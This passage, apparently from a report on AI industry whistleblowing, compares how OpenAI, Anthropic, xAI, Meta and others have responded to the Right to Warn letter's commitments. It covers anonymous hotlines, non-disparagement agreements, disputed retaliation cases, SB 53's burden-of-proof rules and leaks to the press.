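Of the four commitments in the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI has come closest to meeting the one on anonymous reporting. It says it cannot use metadata to identify anonymous callers or writers to its hotline, the Integrity Line. Staff may also go to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first. But OpenAI's Compliance team manages the hotline internally, and staff have to trust the company to keep them anonymous.

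OpenAI has changed less on public speech. It dropped its standard non-disparagement clauses in 2024, which met much of the commitment on criticism, but the new policy gives staff no general right to voice concerns publicly and classes media leaks as misconduct. In a statement about the revision, OpenAI (2026) cited national security and said that its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Outside the EU, then, OpenAI has not accepted the commitment on making confidential information public as a last resort, which divided the letter's readers most.

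Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The published part covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and staff can report these breaches anonymously, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. AIWI welcomed a promise to "measure and verify compliance" but found it unclear how the document related to Anthropic's rules on other violations. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed away from the practice only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

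xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies when AIWI assessed OpenAI's revision. In a November 2025 survey, xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Outsiders cannot compare a private policy with the letter's demands, and a published one does not show how a company treats the people who use it. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish figures on how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. By late 2025 OpenAI had not committed to doing so.

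### Retaliation and leaks

The public evidence of retaliation since the letter consists of a few disputed cases. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

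Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the burden of proof matters most in cases like this. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. But child-safety concerns would rarely meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so this rule would probably not help the executive unless she had reported a breach of law.

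Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who published the memoir *Careless People*. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order against disparaging the company. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. At a public event in London in late 2025, Wynn-Williams mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook, Transformer reported. Her dispute is not about AI safety, but it shows that a major AI developer was still enforcing this kind of agreement more than a year after OpenAI gave it up.

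When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

People inside the companies still leak to the press. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained internal xAI documents and Slack messages about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record video. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who gave a newspaper internal documents about a failed safety test.
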